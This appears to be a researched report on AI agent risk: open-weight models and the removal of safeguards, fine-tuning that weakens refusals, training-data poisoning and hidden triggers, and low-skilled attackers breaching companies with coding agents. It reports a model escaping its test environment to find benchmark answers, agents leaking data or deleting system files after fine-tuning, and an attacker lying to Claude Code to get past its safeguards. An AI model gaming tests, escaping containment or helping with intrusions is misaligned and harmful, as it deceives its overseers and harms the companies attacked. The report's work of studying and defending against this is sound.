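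Wu and colleagues' survey does not settle the question either, because everyone in it already used coding agents and most worked in software. A fair comparison would need a random sample of owners, including people who can't program, with records of what their agents did and a test of how much each owner knew. Such records may be hard to get even from professionals, since only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

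## Downloadable models and the removal of safeguards

Few owners keep records of what their agents do, but a company that rents out a model usually keeps its own. Anthropic used such records to measure how closely people supervised Claude Code. A provider can also search them for misuse, close an account, or replace a model that behaves badly. It can do none of this once a builder downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Running an open-weight model on the operator's own machine would have hidden all of this from the companies.

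Companies usually surround a model with filters that check requests and answers, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can switch these off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusals trained into the parameters are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can at best make harmful changes laborious.

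Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries, adds that people who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that its developer can't make sure they install a fix. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot has since released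 a successor, but anyone who has a copy of K3 can keep using it. Open weights also let people who have a copy keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let outside researchers study the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The loss of control matters more when the model is more capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

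Other estimates measure different abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's findings on general ability and hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, which is especially relevant to agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gives estimates for hacking in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

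| What the estimate measures | Date in 2026 | How far open models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January | 29 May | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | September | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | 16 October | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | July | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

Epoch AI made its hacking estimate before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI tested that model in December and concluded that its July estimate had broadly held.

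Three months is probably a low estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers of open models tune them more closely to those tests. Companies may also have stronger closed models that they have not released, which would make the gap larger. But training on the outputs of closed models may be helping open ones catch up. The Decoder reports that a US government adviser accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

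A model that is six months behind can still be dangerous. In October Epoch AI reported on a test of GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its hacking index. Mozilla had published the code of some security fixes for its Firefox browser before users received the update. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers ran this test, so it shows what the model can do when skilled people use it.

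The best open-weight models are also too big for most people to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so most users would have to rent powerful machines, which costs money and usually leaves a record with their owner. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A hobbyist with one computer can therefore run a model privately, but it will be weaker than the best ones available.

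### A tool that reduced the job to one command

Until late 2025, removing a model's safeguards took some programming and a working knowledge of the internals of language models. In November 2025, a developer released a free tool that does it with a single command. The release was close to a natural experiment on whether a lack of skill had been holding people back. If it had, the number of "uncensored" models, those with safeguards deliberately removed, should have jumped.

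For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for uncensored models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and also checked everything that 15 prolific producers had published. GPT-5 discarded about 30% of the 17,727 results as irrelevant and classified the rest as 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, and 725 blends of several models or collections of harmful training data.

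In the 22 months before the tool came out, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month, 3.8 times as many. The tool was used to make none of the new originals in October 2025, but 55.5% of them in November and 54% in the first quarter of 2026.

The number of known producers rose from about 640 to at least 1,055. These totals appear to be cumulative, so they understate the change in pace. The average number of new producers per month roughly tripled, from about 29 before the tool to about 92 after it.

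### How much of the rise came from the tool

The timing of the rise fits well with the tool being a cause, but 10a Labs had no comparison group. A count of harmless modified models from the same months would have shown how much of the rise was general growth on Hugging Face.

Judging by the study's own figures, something else seems to have been increasing output too. If 54% of the 338 models a month came from the tool, it accounted for about 183 of them, or nearly three quarters of the increase. The other 155 or so still exceed the 89 a month made before. The tool's share may be higher than this, because 10a Labs could not tell how producers had made 21% of the originals, and some of those may have come from the tool. But some of the tool's users would have made uncensored models without it, so the estimate may also overstate the tool's effect.

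A likely second cause is the release of new open-weight models, which gave producers more to work on. Chinese models grew from 1% of new uncensored production in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes this growth to the models' wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models. The average of 89 a month also covers nearly two years, so monthly output may already have been well above it by October 2025.

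The number of uploads also overstates how many people are making these models, because one account can publish many. One account used the tool to publish uncensored versions from 72 model families in 79 days. The tool's users published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 to 3.5 for users of older methods. A few busy accounts could therefore explain much of the rise in models, but not why new producers appeared three times as fast.

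10a Labs also did not measure how skilled the newcomers were. Some probably could not have made an uncensored model before, while others may have been able to but had not thought it worth the effort. The tool almost certainly lowered the skill needed, but the 3.8-fold rise also reflects saved effort.

People who only want to use an uncensored model have less need for the tool, because they can download a model that somebody else has made. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, but this is not very reassuring, because one skilled producer can remove them for everyone.

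### Applications multiplied before the tool appeared

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that included, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. About 30 a month appeared in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to speed up in mid-2025, several months before the tool existed.

It coincided instead with improvements to Ollama, a program that lets people download and start a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A single family of uncensored models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's catalogue includes it. 10a Labs concludes that the number of applications depends more on how easy the models are to install than on how many models exist.

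This argument also rests on timing. AI coding tools were spreading over the same period and made any kind of application easier to write, so projects that use ordinary models probably multiplied too. But the finding is evidence against the idea that the one-command tool started the growth. It also fits the history of agent frameworks, which spread to a wider public when they became easier to install.

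The classifier labeled 411 of the applications (25%) explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, making malware or producing content that the missing safeguards would have blocked. It labeled the other 1,232 ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, and security tools and document processing 16% each. People can use a security tool to test their own network or to break into someone else's, so it is often impossible to tell from the tool's description what it is for.

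No person checked the classifier's decisions, so its error rate is unknown. The labels also don't show whether an application works or has harmed anyone. The applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each, so most seem to be obscure. The search may also have missed the most serious ones, since criminals have good reason to keep their code private.

Many of the underlying models are limited too. About 41% of the uncensored models and copies had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops but a tiny fraction of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size. Uncensored models also don't comply with every unsafe request. They complied with 74.1% in an earlier analysis that 10a Labs cites.

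The malicious applications still show how little a builder now has to do. One GitHub user published two attack tools based on the same ready-made uncensored model, adding only instructions, tools and an interface. Agent frameworks already supply most of these parts and generally accept downloaded models. In addition, 110 applications connect to the chat app Telegram, where people with no technical skill can use an uncensored model by sending it a message.

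### Why removing one copy achieves little

After a producer publishes an uncensored model, other people soon copy it. They compress it to run on ordinary computers and upload the result under their own names. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but one producer's 192 originals had led to about 1,800 copies by others.

Only 24% of producers also made such copies, so most copies belong to someone other than the person who removed the safeguards. The copies are in several file formats and on at least two sites, Hugging Face and Ollama, and no single company controls both. If Hugging Face deletes the original, users can still download the copies, and nobody can delete those that people have saved on their own disks. An account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but the account's models remained available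 elsewhere.

Takedowns might achieve more if they targeted the people who make the copies. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, while 61% of producers had published only one model. However, one of the three mostly converts ordinary models, so banning it would also remove a lot of harmless work. Others could also take the place of banned producers, since the copies are easy to make with partly automated software.

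Bengio and colleagues are somewhat more positive about takedowns. They describe removing models from sites such as Hugging Face as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though not for motivated ones. This is plausible, because a novice who can't find a model in the usual place may give up. However, uncensored models are easy to find in Ollama's catalogue, which lowers the barrier.

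### Keeping dangerous skills out of the model

Since developers can't recall a model, their best chance to prevent harm is before they release it. They can test the worst case by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes themselves. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that even these versions did not reach the level of danger it classes as high. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that removing safeguards exposed more dangerous ability in larger models, so such tests become more important as models grow. Developers can also release a model to gradually larger groups, so they can still change course if early users find a problem.

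Some developers try to keep a model from learning the dangerous skill in the first place. Training a model to refuse leaves the skill intact, so removing the refusals makes it available. If the developer instead filters the relevant material out of the training data, removing the refusals produces a model that complies but lacks the knowledge to help. Someone would then have to train it in the missing skill, which takes suitable material and more expertise than running one command.

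Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. Trying to remove knowledge from a finished model works less well because people can easily restore it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in an earlier *International AI Safety Report* update (2025).

The evidence on filtering is mixed, however. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also a failed attempt on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to do little against simple behaviour such as abusive language, which takes no specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

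In October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the model's general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Unlike 10a Labs, Moonshot had a direct comparison, because it also trained a version without the filtering. On its test of exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so filtering doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%. But the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released model kept about five sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over it.

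The effect was probably modest partly because cuts to the new training material would not erase the hacking knowledge already in Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. General coding skill also helps a model attack software. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5.

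AISI's tests confirm that the filtered model is still good at hacking. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Moonshot did achieve its narrower aim, at least on its own test. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%. The unfiltered Kimi would have been better at hacking than that model, but the released version is not. This argument concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what the alternatives already allow. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can build up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own. A developer that promises only to stay behind the best open model can release a more dangerous model each time a rival does.

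## Cheap fine-tuning and the accidental loss of safeguards

Some people remove a model's safeguards on purpose, but a builder can also weaken them by accident while training the model further for an ordinary job. This can happen even if the training examples contain nothing harmful. This kind of fine-tuning now costs a few dollars.

### What training costs in 2026

Training a leading model from scratch still costs far more than any individual can afford. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training of the models it released, and the rest paid for experiments and other preparation. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, each spent between $140 million and $220 million in a year. Costs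 have risen since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although this covers much more than training.

A hobbyist can afford to train a small model from scratch. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy reported matching OpenAI's GPT-2 in about three hours for about $73. Training the original cost around $43,000 in 2019. A few days later, the time was down to 2.76 hours, according to nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*. But nobody could build a useful agent on a model at this level. Even GPT-3, which is stronger, could not operate a simple browser in 2021 until Nakano and colleagues trained it further.

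Fine-tuning is cheap because somebody else has already paid for the original training. Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning as an online service, lists its rates in *Models & Pricing*. Each million tokens of training costs $0.44 for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Training on 1,000 examples of about 750 words each, with three passes through the set, would cost about $1.30 for the small model and $96 for the large one. Examples for a web agent are longer because they include the text of the pages. A single pass through 1,000 examples of 16,000 tokens each would cost about $7 for the small model and $512 for the large one.

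Builders can also rent the hardware and run the training themselves. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports 108 fine-tuning runs on small models, each taking three to four hours on one chip. Each run cost about $9 on a rented machine with all eight chips kept busy. Using only one of the chips at a time would have raised that to about $75.

### How low-rank fine-tuning works

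These low prices depend on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number and requires extra memory for each one. LoRA leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains much smaller corrections to add to them.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 correction to it is the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each has 32,768 entries, so the computer trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many as in the full matrix. If W is the original matrix, the model then uses W + BA.

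Multiplying B by A produces a full 4,096 by 4,096 table of corrections, so training can still change every entry in the original. It can't change them independently, because each row of corrections has to be a mixture of the same eight patterns. This is enough for many jobs. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), LoRA has become the standard way to fine-tune large models, and one person can use it on a 7-billion-parameter model with a single consumer graphics card. Full fine-tuning is still impractical for most individuals.

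Training so few numbers can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, including whether it refuses harmful requests.

### Better at ordinary tasks, and at harmful ones

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on records of ordinary web or programming tasks and tested them on harmful tasks before and after the training. The harmful web tasks, set on seven mock websites, included buying illegal goods and posting offensive messages. The harmful programming tasks included deleting important system files and sending private data to an outside address.

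| Model and type of training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, programming | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
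| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, programming | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training. One web agent uploaded a file of sensitive medical information, even though the website warned users not to share such data. A programming agent deleted the file that lists a computer's user accounts.

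Some of the increase in harm on web tasks comes from greater ability rather than a loss of safeguards, because a model that can barely use a website will fail at harmful tasks as well as ordinary ones. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after web training, so a drop in refusals can't explain why they did more harm. Before it, they had refused only two of the 63 harmful web tasks, perhaps partly because the standard instructions for the web agents included the line "try your best not to reject user's demand".

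For Llama, both causes seem to have played a part. After training, it completed 24 more of the 63 harmful web tasks and refused 15 fewer. The drop in refusals could explain at most 15 of the additional completions, so at least nine must have another cause.

The programming results are better evidence that safeguards weakened. After training, all five models refused fewer of the test's 2,085 harmful tasks, although GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell only slightly. Llama became no better at ordinary programming tasks but completed many more harmful ones. The paper's inconsistent figures weaken this otherwise very strong comparison. One table gives the trained Llama a success rate of 71.8% on the ordinary tasks, and another gives 84.3%.

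GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash became less safe after fine-tuning, even though they are closed models and their makers kept control of the parameters. Cheap fine-tuning can therefore weaken safeguards whether or not a model is open, although a company that provides the training could test the fine-tuned model before letting a customer use it.

Hahm and colleagues trace part of the problem to the first few words of a response. Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave in the web test began with "I cannot". The training examples show an agent carrying out its task, and after fine-tuning the model was much more likely to start with an action. When the researchers forced a fine-tuned agent to begin with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

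### Examples written by another AI

Someone who wants to fine-tune an agent needs hundreds or thousands of examples, and the easiest way to get them is to have another AI write them. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested how training on such examples affects Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open-weight model. Each training set had about 1,000 records of an agent using tools. Dixit then ran the trained models 1,000 times through a scenario Anthropic designed, in which an agent may leak confidential information.

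| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records that include harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

The harmless records more than doubled or tripled the rate of leaking, depending on which AI wrote them. Claude and Gemini had the same tasks and instructions, so the difference must come from how they wrote the records. The gap was similar with a judge model from either company.

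Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. These actions included shutting down another program or slowing it to free up computing power. Dixit suggests that the intention behind the records also affected the remaining steps, but did not find out how. The tool names looked ordinary, so a builder reading the cleaned-up records would probably have found nothing wrong.

The damage was narrow, since none of the models schemed against its developers in a separate set of tests and blackmail stayed below 3%. The study shows that harmless-looking data can make a model leak more in one situation. But Dixit used one model and a single version of the leaking scenario, and models can react strongly to small changes in wording, so the exact percentages may not hold in other situations.

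Builders can also download training examples, and a stranger may have tampered with them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make such tampering more effective. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then trained a fresh copy of the model in two ways:

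1. A copy trained only on the 5,000 lists never answered in German.
2. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael. It kept to English for everyone else.

Clarke and colleagues argue that the first copy's training data did not show whether the hidden German habit went with the name or with the task of listing numbers, because the two always appeared together. Training linked the habit mainly to the task, so the name had little effect. The ordinary lists showed the same task without the habit, so only the name distinguished the tampered lists.

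The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The tampered examples showed an AI gaming the grading of its work, under an instruction that only passing mattered. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate was 15.7%. The rate did not change under a normal instruction, so a builder who tested the model in the usual way would have missed the increase.

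A careful builder might train a test model on a downloaded data set, find no problem, and add the data to their own. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that this check can miss hidden behaviour, and that the builder's own clean examples may be what activates it. However, the clean data had to resemble the tampered data closely. Unrelated examples did not produce the effect by themselves, and adding them to the mixture weakened it. The researchers made the tampered data themselves, so the study shows that such an attack is possible but not whether anyone has used it.

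### Do newer models have the same problem?

Most of these experiments used small or old models. Thinking Machines withdrew Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from its service in June 2026, though it still offers Qwen3-8B.

Harmless training doesn't always weaken safeguards. The most useful recent check is *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-4B and two small Llama models. It scored their answers to harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help. After training on 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers, Qwen3-4B averaged between 1.00 and 1.12 on three tests, and the Llama models' scores stayed close to their starting values.

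A second set of harmless examples did much more damage. It paired requests that the models tended to refuse before training with ordinary helpful answers, so the models learned to comply instead of refusing. Qwen3-4B's scores rose to about 2 and those of the Llama models to between 2.5 and 2.8. An automatic filter for harmful content flagged none of these examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that a data set's safety depends on what it changes in the model as well as on what it contains.

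This may not explain what happened to Hahm and colleagues' agents, since a model has little reason to refuse ordinary web tasks. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard LoRA training on school maths problems, which are also harmless, substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B, though by less than harmful examples did. But Wang and colleagues' ordinary instructions had little effect on the same Llama model. A builder therefore can't tell from harmless-looking examples whether training will weaken a model's safeguards, and would have to test the model.

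None of these experiments used a model that agent builders would be likely to choose in late 2026, such as Qwen3.8-27B or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Newer models already know how to use tools, so fine-tuning should add less to their ability to carry out harmful tasks. Their refusals could be as fragile as those of older models, or more robust if developers have found better ways to train them. Finding out would require repeating Hahm and colleagues' tests on newer models, which would not cost much at current prices.

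### Remedies, and whether a novice would use them

The strongest reply to these findings is that the damage is cheap to limit. Hahm and colleagues developed a remedy that needs no further training. It uses a carefully chosen opening phrase for the agent's responses, which works better than a blunt "I can't":

1. GPT-4o suggests five phrases that might make the agent refuse harmful tasks but carry on with ordinary ones.
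2. The agent tries each phrase on a small set of both. For the web agents, seven of each were enough.
3. The phrases that did best go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round.
4. After 20 rounds, the builder keeps the phrase with the best overall score.

On average, this raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68.3 percentage points for the web agents and 44.6 for the programming agents. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points. The method also worked on the closed models, where the researchers added the phrase to the end of the user's request because they couldn't control how the response began.

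Results varied by model. With the best phrase, the Llama programming agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks, and adding a separate filter model raised this to 39.1%. Gemini refused 80.8% with the same combination.

Other remedies change the training itself. The method in *RefusalGuard* protected the models' refusals much better than standard LoRA during the maths training and kept most of that training's benefit. *ToolHazard* (2026) further trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B agents in simulated environments where attackers tried to hijack them. The agents got the highest reward only if they finished the job without being hijacked, so they gained nothing by refusing everything. They became safer and better at ordinary tasks, including on a test that other researchers had built.

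Repairing a model afterwards seems harder. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless examples only partly restored a model that had been trained on harmful ones. That model had more to unlearn than one trained only on web tasks, but the result is still a reason to use a remedy from the start.

A novice is unlikely to do so, because nothing appears wrong. The trained agent does its job better than before, and an owner who never asks for anything harmful will never see that it has stopped refusing. The loss matters most when other people can give the agent tasks. It could also make prompt injection more dangerous if the agent becomes more likely to follow a harmful instruction hidden in a web page, although Hahm and colleagues tested only direct requests.

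Even a builder who thinks of testing could choose the wrong test. Dixit's models all lost about the same amount on general safety benchmarks, even though some leaked far more than others. To find the problem, a builder has to run harmful tasks like those the agent might face, in a sealed-off environment, before and after training, which takes more skill than the fine-tuning.

Professionals often don't test for lost safeguards either. Hahm and colleagues point out that researchers who train agents to perform better have rarely considered safety during training. Companies that sell fine-tuning are better placed to catch the problem, because they could run a standard set of harmful tasks on every model before and after training and show the customer the difference.

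### How many hobbyists fine-tune agents?

There is very little evidence on what stopped hobbyists from fine-tuning models, and the closest evidence is about organisations. *ALTO* (2026) describes most organisations as lacking both the expertise and the hardware to do LoRA training on their own, which is why the large cloud companies sell it as a managed service. If that is true of firms with technical staff, cost was probably not what stopped most hobbyists.

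Most beginners also have little reason to fine-tune an agent, since current models already use tools well and an owner can change an agent's behaviour by talking to it. Fine-tuning still requires collecting examples, running the training and connecting the result to a framework, although an AI can help with each step.

Novices are more likely to be affected by models that other people have fine-tuned. Hugging Face has many models modified for particular jobs, and somebody who downloads one because it works well with websites also gets any change the training made to its refusals. The person who trained it may not know that the training weakened those refusals, and so would not mention it in the model's description. Many other people remove safeguards on purpose, but they usually label their models as uncensored.

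## What low-skilled attackers have done with agents

The malicious applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub show that people are trying to build harmful agents, but reports of real break-ins are better evidence of whether they succeed. In several cases from 2026, investigators recovered the attackers' files, including some of their instructions to the AI. The investigators judged these attackers to be "low-skilled", and the reliability of that judgement depends on the evidence they used.

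### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls which traffic may enter a network. Amazon's security team describes the attack in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The team found the attacker's plans, stolen data and code on a publicly accessible server.

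The attacker got in through firewall management pages that the owners had left open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords, and did not need a flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker then used login details stored on the firewalls to enter the networks behind them. In several organisations they copied the whole database of user credentials, and they also tried to get into backup systems. Criminals often do this before locking a victim's files for ransom, but AWS does not report that a ransom demand followed.

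AWS believes this was a Russian-speaking individual or small group who wanted money, and rates their technical skill as low to medium. The evidence for that rating is fairly good, because the files recorded failures as well as successes. The attacker could run standard hacking tools, but could not fix an attack that failed or adapt when a network differed from what the AI had planned for. They noted that one victim's most important systems were "well-protected". When they met good defences, they usually moved on to an easier target.

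The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which AWS does not name. One wrote most of the plans and software, and another gave advice when the attacker got stuck inside a network. AWS says that this much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded team. The attacker seems to have carried out many of the steps personally, so this was closer to vibe coding than to an agent working alone. AWS does not estimate the cost.

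It is hard to tell how much of this the attacker could have done without AI. Guessing common passwords on a huge scale is an old technique, and the Mirai malware took over far more devices that way in 2016. But Mirai's creators could program, and they mainly wanted the devices themselves. AI probably made more difference after the break-ins, when this attacker had to make sense of hundreds of unfamiliar networks.

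### A novice who breached 14 companies

In June 2026 the security research group OALABS described an attacker who left much more of the work to agents. The attacker had broken into a server and was using it to attack others. The server's owner copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine and gave the copy to OALABS. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions.

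The attacker had installed two coding agents on the server, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that Claude Code drove most of the attacks. The attacker often typed only a few vague words, and the agent researched the target, looked for weaknesses, wrote the code and checked whether it worked.

*Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that an amateur hacker used AI agents to take over personal servers and access data from at least 14 companies. He got past most of the agents' safeguards by lying about the purpose of the work. Claude estimated how much money he could make from the victims. The Claude model he used, Opus, was not Anthropic's most capable at the time.

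The session records are the best evidence of low skill in any of these cases, because they show what the attacker contributed and what the agent did. Kashif also cites the attacker's spelling mistakes and his use of the same agent to edit his CV, which revealed his name and location. These details are less convincing, because many people type carelessly to a chatbot or write in a second language, and leaving a CV in the records shows only that he was bad at staying anonymous.

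His most ambitious attempt, to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency, failed. An agent that can break into a company's systems may not be able to do the rest of what a profitable crime requires.

### A hundred companies for about $5,000

The third campaign breached the most companies. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes how Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched it happen. Fagerland was scanning the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, a free framework in which several agents work on a problem together. From early October, he found about two dozen copies that people were using maliciously, and he could follow what their agents were doing.

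The most active user was a Chinese-speaking hacker who had started on 25 September. The instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja.

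Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or $50 for each successful break-in. That is about $4 for each site the agents tried, so the hacker could afford to fail more than nine times out of ten. The estimate leaves out the hacker's time and any other costs.

A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours of continuous probing. A hundred would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Besides supplying skill, agents could therefore keep probing sites that a human attacker might have given up on after an hour.

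The damage is less clear than the number of break-ins. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support material. Another hacker whom Fagerland watched stole a large amount of credit card data.

This is also the weakest of the three cases as evidence about novices. Fagerland said that some of the agents' techniques were "not script kiddie stuff", meaning that they were beyond an amateur who only runs other people's programs, but this describes the agents' skill rather than the hacker's. The hacker's instructions were short but outlined preferred methods, which suggests some knowledge of the subject. The hacker may have been an expert who could have attacked any one of these sites by hand and used agents to attack 1,200.

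### Investigators mostly see careless attackers

All three attackers were bad at protecting themselves. One stored unencrypted plans on a public server, another left his session records on a machine whose owner could read them, and the third ran an exposed instance of Cairn. They had enough skill to run an attack but not to secure the system they ran it from. Ordinary owners of agents are at risk for the same reason, since they can run an agent without knowing how to secure it.

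Careful attackers are less likely to leave a complete record for researchers to find, so well-documented cases probably overrepresent careless ones. Some of those will be novices, but experienced criminals can be careless too. These cases show that people with little skill can break into companies with AI's help, but we can't tell from them what share of attackers have little skill.

### Free attack frameworks

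Attackers now use several free frameworks, including Cairn, whose creator says it was not designed for hacking. Others were built for penetration testing, in which an organisation asks someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, Sabin (2026) explains that the user provides a target and an objective. Agents then make a plan, look for a way in, share what they find and try something else when an attempt fails. Agents that sort an inbox use the same basic loop with different tools.

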